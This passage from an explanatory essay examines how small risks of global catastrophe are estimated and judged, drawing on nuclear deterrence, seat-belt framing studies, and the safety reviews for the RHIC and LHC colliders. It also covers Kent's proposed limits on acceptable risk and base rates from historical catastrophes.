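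The formula is therefore fairly dependable for a lifetime or a century, as long as the yearly chance is about right. Over thousands of years, the result depends mostly on the assumption that the yearly chance stays the same.

### Many reactors and one world

When a core melts at one reactor, the others can keep running while engineers find out what went wrong. After Three Mile Island, the American nuclear industry set up an institute to share reports of faults and mistakes between plants. A fleet's hazard rate can therefore fall partly because operators learn from its accidents.

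Starr assumed that society had found an acceptable balance of risks through trial and error. That assumption may hold for cars and skiing, but it can't apply to extinction, because the first error would kill everyone.

The nuclear industry once had a milder version of this problem. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, about Thomas Wellock's history of nuclear regulation, explains that the industry had no major accidents in its first fifteen years, so engineers had no failure rate from which to predict the next failure.

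Near misses can partly replace accidents as evidence. Martin Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, gives the example of Concorde, which had no fatal crash until July 2000. In that crash a tyre hit debris, burst and ruptured a fuel tank, and the leaking fuel caught fire and brought the aircraft down. Concorde's tyres had been failing ten to a hundred times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had pierced a fuel tank. Anyone who studied those incidents could have seen that the aircraft was much more dangerous than its lack of fatal crashes suggested. Near misses are probably the best evidence we can get about some worldwide dangers, but we still have to guess how likely the remaining steps to disaster were.

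### Why the loss may be larger than the death toll

In his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. He thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, though he expected most people to say the opposite.

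Parfit argued that the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone is greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war. With today's population, the 99% war would kill about 8.1 billion people and leave 82 million, roughly the population of Germany. Those survivors could have descendants and rebuild. Killing them too would add only 1% to the toll, but it would also prevent everything people might do in the future. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and Parfit pointed out that the Earth should remain habitable for at least another billion years.

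A review of Ord's *The Precipice* on the blog Slate Star Codex makes the same point with Adam and Eve. If they had died in an accident soon after their creation, the death toll would have been two, but nobody else would ever have lived.

Many people think that future people don't count in this way. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in the 1970s that we are in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. On his view, someone who never exists loses nothing, so the war that kills 100% is worse than the one that kills 99% mainly because it kills another 82 million people. This fits the ordinary belief that a couple who decide not to have children don't wrong the children they might have had. But most people also think it would be wrong to create a child whose life would be nothing but suffering. It is hard to explain why future misery counts against creating someone if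 future happiness doesn't count in favour.

Another objection accepts that future people count but doubts that humanity would recover from the smaller war. Alexandrie and Eden, in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective*, point out that recovery depends on how many children the survivors choose to have. According to a summary of the paper, *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective*, the population does not return to its former path in two of the three standard economic models of fertility. It does in the third, the Malthusian model, where natural resources limit the population, but there expanding the supply of resources would do more for the long-run population than saving lives.

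If a war killed 99% of people and the population stayed at 1% of what it would otherwise have been, the war would also prevent 99% of future lives. The difference between peace and that war would then be bigger than the difference between that war and extinction, as most people initially thought. A permanently tiny population seems unlikely, since humanity has grown from smaller numbers before. But birth rates in many rich countries are now too low to replace the population, so recovery isn't guaranteed.

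How much future is at stake also depends on the yearly chance of catastrophe. At a constant 1 in 4,000 a year, humanity would last 4,000 years on average, and removing the danger for one year would add one year to that average. If the danger lasted only a century and humanity then survived for a million years, removing one year of danger would add about 240 years. The argument from an enormous future is therefore strongest for people who believe the danger is temporary.

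Even people convinced by Parfit's argument have to decide how much to do about it. In an essay on preventing human extinction, Beckstead, Singer and Wage leave open how important this aim is compared with others, such as helping the global poor. The objection to a yearly 1-in-4,000 risk applies either way, because the risk exceeds the limits that nuclear regulators set for the public, and those limits count only living people.

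### The same risk per trip and per lifetime

Describing a risk over a different period seems to change what people do about it. In the 1970s few American drivers wore seat belts, although most knew that belts worked. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein suggested in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (1978) that drivers were thinking about one trip at a time. The researchers estimated that about 1 in 3.5 million trips ended in a fatal accident and 1 in 100,000 in a disabling injury. Those chances are easy to ignore, especially for someone who has driven safely for years.

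The average American made about 800 car trips a year, or 40,000 in fifty years of driving. Over that many trips, the chance of a fatal accident is about 1% and the chance of at least one disabling injury is about 33%. Both come from the formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the risk per trip and n is the number of trips.

The researchers recruited 79 people through a university newspaper in Oregon and divided them at random into two groups. One group saw the chances of death and injury for a single trip, while the other saw the chances for 40,000 trips. These were the results:

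| | Single-trip figures | Lifetime figures |
|---|---|---|
| Expected to change their use of belts (single trip) or wear them more (lifetime) | 10% | 39% |
| Favoured a law requiring belts or air bags | 54% | 78% |

The participants then saw both sets of figures, and 80% found the lifetime argument for wearing belts more convincing.

The experiment doesn't prove that the numbers alone made the difference. The single-trip group also read that belts were "just not necessary", while the lifetime group read that they were "quite important". These statements could have influenced people as much as the probabilities did. Participants also reported only what they intended to do, and the researchers warned that the effect might fade after more safe trips.

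Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher reported more direct evidence in 2006 that the time period matters. People shown the risk of flooding over thirty years perceived more danger than people shown the risk over one year. However, Americans started wearing seat belts mainly for other reasons. Only about one in seven wore them in 1985, according to *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity*. States then began to require belts, and today about nine in ten people in front seats use them. Sandman (2016), in *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events*, credits traffic tickets, habit and children who made a fuss if their parents didn't buckle up. Researchers also recommend making belts a habit, so that people don't judge the risk afresh on every trip (Association for Psychological Science, *Why People Buckle Up in Cars, But Not in Cabs*).

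The lifetime figure makes the benefit of a seat belt easier to notice, but it doesn't strengthen the case for wearing one, because the effort of fastening the belt adds up along with the risk. Suppose fastening a belt takes five seconds, a belt halves the chance of death, and a fatal crash shortens the victim's life by forty years. On each trip, five seconds of effort then saves three minutes of life on average. Over 40,000 trips, about 56 hours of effort saves about 2,000 hours of life, which is the same ratio.

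Ignoring a small chance is much more dangerous if the loss would be ruinous. In an earlier farm-management game run by Slovic and colleagues, players could insure against several hazards for $500 each. The average loss from each hazard was just under $500, so the insurance was equally good value each time. Yet 73% of the players insured against a 1-in-4 chance of losing $1,980, and only 33% insured against a 1-in-500 chance of losing $247,500, which would have made them lose the farm.

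### Extinction and car crashes

The 2016 claim that Americans are more likely to die in an extinction event than in a car crash used a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction from the *Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2006), which the economist Nicholas Stern wrote for the British government. Stern had to decide how much weight to give to benefits in the distant future. He thought it wrong to count people's welfare for less just because they will live later, but he allowed for the possibility that nobody will be alive to benefit.

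To weigh future costs and benefits, Stern assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. By the survival formula, a benefit a hundred years from now then counts for (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, of the same benefit today. Stern wasn't trying to forecast extinction. If his rate held for the next 10,000 years, humanity would have only about a 1-in-22,000 chance of surviving that long.

Sandman describes how the assumption came to be presented as a forecast. The Global Priorities Project, a research group in Oxford, first wrote in its report that Stern had "suggested" the 0.1% chance. In a full-page summary in the same report, the project called it an "estimate" and added the comparison with car crashes, which *The Atlantic* made the centre of an article. After a critic on Tumblr pointed out where the number came from, the project published a correction that linked to the critique. *The Atlantic*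 also corrected its article, but in its note it gave the chance as .01 instead of .001.

Other critics disputed the arithmetic. *Atrocious Math Mars Atlantic "Mass Extinction" Article* (2016) objects that a total for a hundred years exaggerates the risk to most people, who have far less than a century left to live, and that many would die of other causes first. The first objection is correct about the widely quoted 9.5% chance of extinction per century, which Geier compared with a 1-in-120 lifetime chance of dying in a car crash. (He gave the latter as 1.2%, but it is 0.83%.) But shortening the period reduces both risks. Over 78 years, a yearly chance of 0.1% adds up to 7.5%, still about nine times the risk from car crashes. The comparison failed mainly because nobody had estimated the 0.1% yearly chance.

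Sandman thought the error hardly affected the project's main point, that people who take precautions against car crashes should also take some against global catastrophes. That seems right for cheap precautions, but for expensive ones the difference between a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 million matters a great deal.

### Nuclear deterrence and nuclear power plants

In 2008, Hellman, an emeritus professor of electrical engineering at Stanford, estimated the yearly chance of catastrophe from one way nuclear deterrence could fail, a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962. He put the chance of an event that could start such a crisis at 6% a year, and assumed that a third of these events become major crises, which gives a 2% yearly chance of a major crisis. He then estimated a 10% to 50% chance that someone uses a nuclear weapon in the crisis, and the same range for the chance that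 this leads to full-scale war. Multiplying these gives a chance of 0.02% to 0.5% a year. The test value of 0.025% is close to the bottom of this range.

Hellman compared these numbers with the risk from nuclear power. He estimated that a modern plant has a less than one-in-a-million chance of catastrophic failure each year. He wrote that living with nuclear deterrence is therefore as risky as having at least 200 to 5,000 nuclear plants built around your home. On the same scale, a yearly chance of 1 in 4,000 is equivalent to 250 plants.

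The comparison is rough. One in a million is a calculated figure for modern plants, whereas the world's reactors have had about one accident with a large release per 10,000 reactor-years. At that rate, Hellman's range would equal the risk from only 2 to 50 plants. But most of a plant's neighbours would survive even a bad accident, while far fewer people would survive a full-scale nuclear war.

On the website of the Federation of American Scientists, Hellman also applied a military standard from a 1957 report on accidental nuclear explosions by Sandia, an American nuclear-weapons laboratory. It implied that an acceptable chance of full-scale nuclear war would be about 0.0005% a year, or 1 in 200,000. A 1-in-4,000 yearly chance is fifty times as high. Hellman acknowledged that the standard was open to question.

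In his later work, Hellman raised his estimate of the total risk to about 1% a year. At that rate, a child born today would have about a 57% chance of experiencing a nuclear war in an 85-year life, compared with 2.1% at a yearly rate of 1 in 4,000. The lack of a nuclear war so far doesn't show which rate is closer to the truth, because even at 1% a year the world would have had about an even chance of getting through the 66 years from 1955 without one.

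He based the higher figure partly on near misses. President Kennedy put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If the odds were one in three, the crisis carried about as much risk of war as 1,600 years with a 1-in-4,000 chance each year.

The risk clearly varies from year to year. Hellman thinks the worst month of that crisis probably accounted for more than 10% of all the risk in those 66 years. He uses a constant rate anyway, because nobody knows when the next such month will come. A constant rate is reasonable for a lifetime forecast, but it doesn't help someone deciding whether to leave a city this week.

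### One month in London

Some people in London faced that decision after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Samotsvety's forecast of 24 micromorts for the following month came from multiplying four estimates. J. Peter Scoblic, a researcher on nuclear strategy at the think tank New America, went through them and gave his own:

| Step | Samotsvety | Scoblic |
|---|---|---|
| Russia and NATO fight a nuclear war that kills at least one person within a month | 0.067% | 0.10% |
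| If so, a nuclear weapon hits London | 18% | 65% |
| If so, a well-informed person has failed to get out | 25% | 70% |
| Share of the people still there who die | 78% | 78% |
| Risk of death | 24 micromorts | about 360 micromorts |

Scoblic's result is about fifteen times as high, mostly because he was more pessimistic than Samotsvety about whether leaders could stop a nuclear war from spreading once it had begun. Samotsvety thought they probably could, which would save London in most cases and otherwise give people time to leave. Experts have argued about this since the start of the Cold War with very little evidence, and Scoblic thought even 50% would be a reasonable answer for the second step.

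If the danger had stayed at the level Samotsvety estimated for a year, it would have totaled 288 micromorts, slightly more than the test value of 250. But the forecast covered one month of a crisis, and the risk could have risen or fallen sharply the following month.

Scoblic also objected to describing nuclear war in micromorts or hours of lost work, which he worried "sanitizes the threat" and could make governments less willing to prevent it. Micromorts suit the question Samotsvety was answering, because a person deciding whether to leave London can compare 24 micromorts with the cost of moving out for a month. They are much less useful to a government. If each of the 1.6 million people in central London had a risk of 24 micromorts, the expected number of deaths would be 38, about the toll of a very bad coach crash, but a strike that caught them all at home would kill about 1.25 million.

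## What limits have scientists set on the chance of destroying the world?

Arthur Compton, one of the physicists who ran the American atomic bomb project, reportedly said he would have stopped the work if it had carried more than a three-in-a-million chance of destroying the Earth. A 1-in-4,000 chance is about 83 times as high. Half a century later, physicists debating the risks of particle colliders discussed much stricter limits, from about one in a billion per year down to one in ten billion trillion. None of these limits is legally binding, but they are among the few proposed specifically for the end of the world.

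### Igniting the atmosphere

During the Second World War, some scientists on the bomb project worried that an atomic explosion might set fire to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei that collide fast enough can fuse and release energy. If that energy heated the surrounding air enough to make more nitrogen fuse, the reaction might spread around the planet. The hydrogen in seawater raised a similar worry.

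Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller analysed the problem in a Los Alamos report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, dated 1946, a year after the first bomb test. They compared the energy that hot air would gain from fusion with the energy it would lose as radiation. A reaction can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss, and they found that the loss was larger.

Kent (2002), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, describes their argument as convincing and based on well-established physics. They acknowledged a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in a more complicated way than they had assumed, and they wanted more experiments. But they gave no figure for that possibility and no results from which someone could calculate one.

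Compton's figure comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed him. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* quotes her account. Compton told her that he would not have gone ahead if the chances had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly less.

Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, denied in 1976 that anyone had found such a probability. He said ignition "is simply impossible". In 2000 he told Kent through a colleague that Compton had made up the figure "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". Bethe's account fits the physics better, because comparing two amounts of energy shows whether the fire can spread but doesn't give a probability. The calculated risk also came out just below Compton's limit, which is a little suspicious.

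However, Compton lived for three years after the article appeared and apparently never corrected it, so Kent infers that he did give the figure. It is worthless as an estimate of the danger, but it may show how much danger Compton would have accepted. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone meant about 7,000 expected deaths. Compton also told Buck that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. He can't have meant this quite literally, because it would rule out any risk.

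Compton's limit also applied to the whole project, not to each year. At a 1-in-4,000 chance of catastrophe per year, the world would take on that much risk every four or five days.

### What the Moon shows about strangelets

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. A reader asked *Scientific American* whether it might create a black hole. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study by Eric Johnson, the physicist Frank Wilczek replied that black holes were not a credible danger, but he mentioned that particles called strangelets might cause a disaster, though he thought this was "not plausible" either. Newspapers reported the idea anyway, and Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the danger.

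Ordinary nuclei contain two kinds of quark, called up and down. Some theorists think that matter that also contains a third kind, the strange quark, might be more stable. A strangelet would be a small lump of this matter. Nuclei are positively charged, so a negatively charged strangelet would attract and absorb them one after another, growing until it had turned the whole Earth into a ball about 200 metres across. A positively charged strangelet would repel nuclei and do no harm.

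Busza, Jaffe and colleagues (1999), in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, found that a disaster would require four things:

- Strange matter is stable.
- Even very small lumps of it last long enough to be dangerous.
- Collisions between nuclei can produce such lumps.
- The lumps have a negative charge.

They thought each of these was unlikely. For example, a strangelet would have to form in a fireball about ten times too hot for it.

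They also looked for evidence that depended less on theory. The physicists Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson had written in *Nature*, "The word 'unlikely', however many times it is repeated, just isn't enough". Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been hitting the Moon for about 5 billion years. The Moon has iron in its surface and no atmosphere to shield it, so iron nuclei have collided there about 10²⁸ times. RHIC would produce only about 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions in ten years. If it made even one dangerous strangelet in that time, we would expect the collisions on the Moon to have made about 10¹⁷, but the Moon has survived.

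But a cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so the debris flies off at high speed, and a fast strangelet would probably break up when it hit other nuclei. RHIC's beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could come out almost at rest and survive. The reviewers therefore had to guess how many lunar strangelets would have survived. They also had to decide which lunar collisions were similar enough to RHIC's. Their bounds on the chance of disaster over ten years depend heavily on that choice:

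| Lunar collisions used for comparison | First version | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Iron with iron, at lower energy than RHIC | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 50 billion |
| Gold with iron, at lower energy than RHIC | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| Iron with iron, at RHIC's energy | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Gold with iron, at RHIC's energy | no limit | no limit |

The first version gives numbers of strangelets, which convert into these bounds. On the assumptions in the third row, if RHIC were going to make one dangerous strangelet, about 10,000 would already have survived on the Moon. None did, so RHIC's chance of making one must be below roughly 1 in 10,000.

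In that version the reviewers wrote that the assumptions in the second and third rows left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent, who gives the weaker bound as 1 in 5,000, replied that "no sane person" would try to reassure the public with such a number. The reviewers' own figures imply 1 in 10,000, but his complaint hardly depends on a factor of two. (At the test value, the risk over ten years would be about 1 in 400.)

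After Kent's criticism, the reviewers refined their calculation, which made the bounds ten times lower, and removed the remark about comfort. They also said they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. The published review gives their weakest revised bound as 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 100,000. Kent's paper gives that figure in one place and 2 × 10⁻⁵ in another.

As Kent understood it, the US government had approved the experiments on the basis of the first version. Brookhaven's website still linked to that version in October 2002.

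### Looking for exploding stars

In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (1999), physicists Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, tried to avoid the problem of fast debris. They considered cosmic rays that collide head-on in space, as the beams do at RHIC. A slow strangelet from such a collision would drift in the gas between the stars until some of the gas formed a new star. The strangelet would then consume the star, probably in an explosion like a supernova.

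Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy every thousand years and can explain them without strangelets. Dar and colleagues assumed that strangelets could raise that number by at most half. On that assumption, RHIC's chance of destroying the Earth is at most 1 in 50 million over ten years. If strangelets consumed stars too slowly to cause visible explosions, the bound could be a hundred times weaker.

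They also used the Moon's survival to set a rough bound of about 1 in 1,000 over five years, or about 1 in 5,000 per year. This is slightly below the test value of 1 in 4,000, and they treated it as a reason to look for a stronger argument.

They concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years", which is wrong. Their upper bound on the risk was 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year, so the chance of disaster over that time could be anywhere from zero to about 63%.

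The bound also depends on which nuclei could make strangelets. For the heavy-ion experiment planned at CERN's next collider, the same argument gives a safety margin about 53,000 times smaller, which limits the chance to roughly 1 in 1,000 over ten years. Dar and colleagues suggested looking for better limits for that experiment. If iron nuclei can make strangelets as easily as lead nuclei, the limit improves by a factor of about 100 billion, because iron is much more common in cosmic rays.

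The published Brookhaven review describes another gap. A strangelet might last long enough to start growing on Earth but decay in space before it could reach a star. The reviewers thought the necessary assumptions were highly contrived, but admitted that if all of them were true, observation alone could not provide an entirely satisfactory limit. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (Kent, 2000) also examined ways the bounds could fail.

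### A bound is not an estimate

Suppose doctors give a new drug to 3,000 people and nobody dies from it. A statistician can then be 95% confident that the drug kills fewer than about 1 in 1,000 patients. That is an upper bound, and the true rate may be zero. If the doctors had treated only 300 people, the bound would have been about 1 in 100, even though the drug was just as safe.

The strangelet figures are also upper bounds on the risk. If the assumptions are right, a larger risk would contradict what we see in the sky. Most physicists thought the chance that RHIC would destroy the world was zero or very close to it, so the figure of 1 in 50 million should not be reported as their belief. Compton's figure, as Buck reported it, was an estimate rather than a bound, though apparently a baseless one.

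Kent's rule is that if an upper bound on a risk is our only reassurance, we should ask whether we would go ahead if the risk were exactly that high. This seems right, because we would have no evidence that the risk is lower. A company that has tested its drug on only 300 people can't sell it to millions just because the true death rate may be zero.

The reviewers replied that theory alone was enough to exclude a disaster, because several independent arguments would all have to be wrong for one to happen. Kent accepts that this position is defensible but says it isn't the case they first made to the public. He also warns against simply multiplying the chance that the theory is wrong by the bounds from observation, because those bounds rely on some of the same theory and one mistake could weaken both.

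### How Kent reached one in a quadrillion

Kent asked how low a bound on the risk would have to be to justify an experiment without help from theory. With about 6 billion people alive, a bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ allows up to 120 expected deaths, and Brookhaven's bound of 1 in 100,000 allows up to 60,000. He then asked whether the US government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 members of the public, perhaps through radiation. The government surely would not have, despite the scientific benefits. Kent guessed that most people would set the limit below about ten deaths.

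De Rújula told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. Kent did so to calculate the largest number of expected deaths that the bound allows, which was 120. The criticism would have been fair if he had presented that number as a forecast, but he didn't.

The comparison works only if a tiny chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as certainly killing 120 people. Kent appealed to risk aversion, which leads people to pay more for insurance than they expect to lose without it, but even someone who gives every death equal weight would treat the two cases as equally bad. A person could still prefer the gamble because it will almost certainly kill nobody, but a government with this preference would sometimes choose the option that kills more people on average.

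Kent then looked for an official standard. The National Radiological Protection Board, which advised the British government on radiation, had published limits for stores of solid nuclear waste. The yearly risk of serious harm had to be below 1 in 100,000, and operators had to keep reducing it until it was below 1 in a million. Unlikely natural events that could cause serious harm had a separate limit of 1 in a million per year. These limits protected the "critical group", the people most at risk because of where or how they live, who usually number between a few and a few hundred.

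Kent assumed that an accident would kill about five of them. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of five deaths is 5 × 10⁻⁶ expected deaths a year. Dividing this by 6 billion gives the chance of killing everyone that has the same expected deaths:

5 × 10⁻⁶ ÷ (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 8 × 10⁻¹⁶, or about 10⁻¹⁵ per year

That is one in a quadrillion, roughly a thousand times stricter than the British limit for industrial accidents would be if it were extended to the death of everyone on Earth, with the allowed probability falling in proportion to the number of deaths. Kent thought the acceptable risk should be much lower still.

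This is the weakest step in Kent's argument, because the Board limited the risk to each person, not the total number of deaths. It would presumably have used the same limit for a critical group of 500, and Kent's method would then give a result a hundred times more lenient. If only individual risk matters, the Board's limit would allow a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing everyone. The exploding-star bound on RHIC is 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year, which is 500 times below that limit but 2 million times above Kent's.

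RHIC therefore passes easily or fails badly, depending on whether the number of victims counts. Kent is probably right that it should. Hardly anyone thinks a danger to five people and an equally likely danger to all of humanity deserve the same precautions. But the claim that numbers should count is Kent's own moral judgment, and the radiation policy doesn't establish it.

The test value fails either way. It is 250 times the individual limit and 250 billion times Kent's.

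### Future lives and asteroids

Kent's stricter limit, 10⁻²² per year, also counts people who haven't been born. He supposed that humanity might last the billion years the Earth has left, with a population of 10 billion and lifespans of a hundred years. That makes 10¹⁷ future lives, which is 10 million times the population he assumed, so he made the limit 10 million times lower.

He called this calculation crude. Its result depends mostly on how long humanity would otherwise last. If we faced a constant 1-in-4,000 chance of extinction every year from other causes, we would last 4,000 years on average. The same method would then count only about 40 future lives for each person alive today, and would lower the limit by a factor of about 40 instead of 10 million.

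Kent supported the idea with the Board's rule that people living at any time in the future deserve at least as much protection as people alive now. But that rule protects people who will exist, for example from a leaking waste store, so it doesn't imply that preventing someone from existing is as bad as killing them. Kent admitted that it is hard to say who bears the loss when future people never exist.

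Several people involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven had considered a much looser standard, the "asteroid test". The chance that an asteroid 10 kilometres wide hits the Earth is about 1 in 100 million per year, and Kent put the yearly risk of human extinction from such an impact at between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. Under this test, a new risk is acceptable if it is below about 1 in a billion per year. RHIC's exploding-star bound of 2 in a billion doesn't quite pass.

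| Proposed limit | Chance of killing everyone | The test value is |
|---|---|---|
| Compton, according to Buck | 3 in a million, for the whole project | 83 times as high |
| Asteroid test | 1 in a billion per year | 250,000 times as high |
| Kent, counting only people now alive | 10⁻¹⁵ per year | 250 billion times as high |
| Kent, counting future lives | 10⁻²² per year | 2.5 × 10¹⁸ times as high |

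Kent objected that one risk doesn't justify adding another. For example, the fact that far more people die naturally would not excuse an industry that killed 10,000 people a year without their consent. He also pointed out that we may be able to prevent asteroid impacts. The industry example is persuasive, but comparing a new danger with the risk from asteroids at least shows whether it would noticeably change humanity's prospects.

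Other critics told Kent that his limits ignored the benefits of research or would make progress impossible. He agreed that large benefits might justify a higher risk, but said scientists would then have to argue that the risk was worth taking instead of calling it negligible. He also thought that more theoretical work and cautious early experiments could have greatly lowered the bounds on RHIC's risk. He wanted society to agree on limits well before any experiment that might need them, and to leave the debate to experts with no stake in the result.

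### The evidence only survivors can see

Some arguments that colliders are safe rely on the fact that the Earth, or the universe around it, has survived so far. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that this may be very weak evidence of safety, because observers can only find themselves on a planet that hasn't been destroyed, however often planets are destroyed.

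The problem is worst for vacuum decay, which the Brookhaven reviewers also considered. Empty space might not be in its most stable state, and a violent enough collision might tip it into a more stable one. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Cosmic rays have collided a vast number of times without causing this anywhere that could have affected us, so the reviewers calculated an upper limit of 2 × 10⁻³⁶ on the chance that RHIC would cause it. But nobody could have observed the opposite result, because light from the event would have arrived at the same moment as the destruction.

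The survival of the Moon and the stars is better evidence, because people could in principle have seen them destroyed. RHIC started in 2000 and ran for about a quarter of a century without destroying the world, but that record is the weakest kind of evidence because nobody would have survived to report a catastrophe.

Tegmark and Bostrom tried to find a bound without this flaw. They argued that if catastrophes were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before their region was likely to have been destroyed. The Earth formed rather late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. They compared this date with an estimate of when habitable planets formed across the universe, and concluded with 99.9% confidence that such catastrophes happen less than once per billion years on average. They also assumed that the natural risk is at least a thousand times the risk from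 colliders, so they bounded the collider risk at 10⁻¹² per year, which they called "reassuringly small".

Kent disagreed in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*. If disasters strike existing planets at a constant rate, a planet that formed early is as likely to survive its first few billion years as one that formed late, so we can't infer the rate from the Earth's age. Tegmark and Bostrom's method works only for disasters that could also have struck before the planet existed and stopped it from forming. Vacuum decay could have done that, but asteroids couldn't, and strangelets probably couldn't either. For strangelets and black holes, Tegmark and Bostrom also argued from the fact that no other planet in our solar system has been converted into strange matter or a black hole.

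Kent also questioned the factor of a thousand, because the most cautious assumptions in the Brookhaven review support only a factor of ten. He denied that a risk of 10⁻¹² was reassuring. That risk is a thousand times his own limit, although it would just meet the extended British limit of 1 in 820 billion.

### How CERN argued that its collider was safe

CERN published a new safety review, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), when its Large Hadron Collider (LHC) was nearly complete. The review began with cosmic rays, more than 3 × 10²² of which have hit the Earth with at least as much effective energy as an LHC collision. Each of the LHC's two main detectors would record about 10¹⁷ collisions over its planned life, so cosmic rays have already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes on Earth and about 10³¹ across the visible universe.

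For microscopic black holes, the review has several layers of argument:

1. According to Einstein's theory of gravity, the LHC can't make black holes at all. It could do so only if space has extra dimensions that make gravity much stronger at tiny distances.
2. If it did make them, they should vanish almost at once by giving off Hawking radiation, which Stephen Hawking predicted in the 1970s. Nobody has observed this radiation directly. But a black hole made from ordinary particles should also be able to decay back into them.
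3. If some black holes were stable after all, most would have an electric charge. Cosmic rays would have made the same objects, and the Earth and the Sun would have stopped them. Both are still here.
4. A stable black hole without a charge could pass straight through the Earth if a cosmic ray made it, while one from the LHC might be slow enough to stay. White dwarfs and neutron stars are so dense that they would stop even the fast ones. Those stars have survived for a very long time, so the black holes must be harmless.

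The last argument solves the problem of fast debris. It also avoids much of the survivor problem, because we could have noticed if dense stars kept disappearing.

Ellis and colleagues could use results from RHIC to assess the risk from strangelets. The particles RHIC produced fitted a simple model based on temperature and the balance of matter and antimatter. The same model implies that the LHC would be even less likely than RHIC to make strangelets, if they exist.

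Ellis and colleagues concluded that there was "no basis for any conceivable threat", without saying what level of risk would have been too high. They avoided the Brookhaven reviewers' mistake of calling a weak bound comfortable, but they also gave outsiders no standard for checking the decision. Kent had asked for experts with no stake in the result, but four of the five reviewers on Ellis's team worked at CERN.

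*The Black Hole Case* traces how CERN's safety argument about black holes changed from relying on their evaporation in 2003 to relying on cosmic rays and a set of eight white dwarfs by 2008. The later argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on Hawking's prediction that black holes evaporate. But CERN had already declared the collider safe in 2003 using the evaporation argument, which its own physicists later thought needed more support.

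## Can an estimate this small be trusted?

An airline with 4,000 flights a day would find out within weeks if its chance of a crash was 1 in 4,000 per flight. If the chance of a catastrophe was estimated at 1 in 4,000 per year, even 4,000 years without one would leave a lot of doubt about whether the estimate was right. Most estimates of very rare disasters therefore depend on calculation or judgement, and the chance of a mistake in either can be larger than the estimated chance of disaster.

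A number like 1 in 4,000 could come from any of four methods, each of which needs different evidence:

| Method | What it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Counting events | Many repetitions under similar conditions | Deaths per general anaesthetic |
| Modelling failures | A nearly complete list of the ways to disaster, a failure rate for each part, and knowledge of which failures share a cause | Core damage at a reactor |
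| Historical base rates | A set of past events similar enough to the one we fear | Famines, wars and epidemics |
| Expert judgement | People whose earlier forecasts of similar events came true about as often as they predicted | A nuclear strike on London |

The best estimates combine several methods. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes how scientists do this for asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. They also use data from nuclear weapons tests to help calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin the world's farming. This works because an asteroid impact depends only on physical laws. Nobody has comparable laws for how wars start or how people use a new technology.

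### Four thousand quiet years

By the survival formula, a catastrophe with a yearly chance p has a 5% chance of not happening in n years when p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 4,000 years without a catastrophe, the rule gives 3/4,000, or about 1 in 1,300 per year. The usual 95% standard rules out only rates higher than that, so the true rate could still be about three times 1 in 4,000. To rule out everything above 1 in 4,000, we would need about 12,000 years without a catastrophe, which is roughly as long as people have farmed.

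Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. By the same rule, going that long without a civilisation-ending nuclear war excludes only yearly chances above about 1 in 27.

Our species is about 300,000 years old, which seems to put the natural risk of extinction below 1 in 100,000 a year. But we could not have observed our own extinction, a problem Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out when writing about colliders. Other species provide better evidence because we can observe their extinctions.

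### What past catastrophes suggest

The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, used Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters to estimate how often very large numbers of people die. He found 11 events since 1500 that each killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, which implies a chance of about 2% a year. For events that kill at least 10%, he estimates a chance of 0.2% a year. A 1-in-4,000 yearly chance of losing a tenth of humanity would be an eighth of that, which is low by historical standards.

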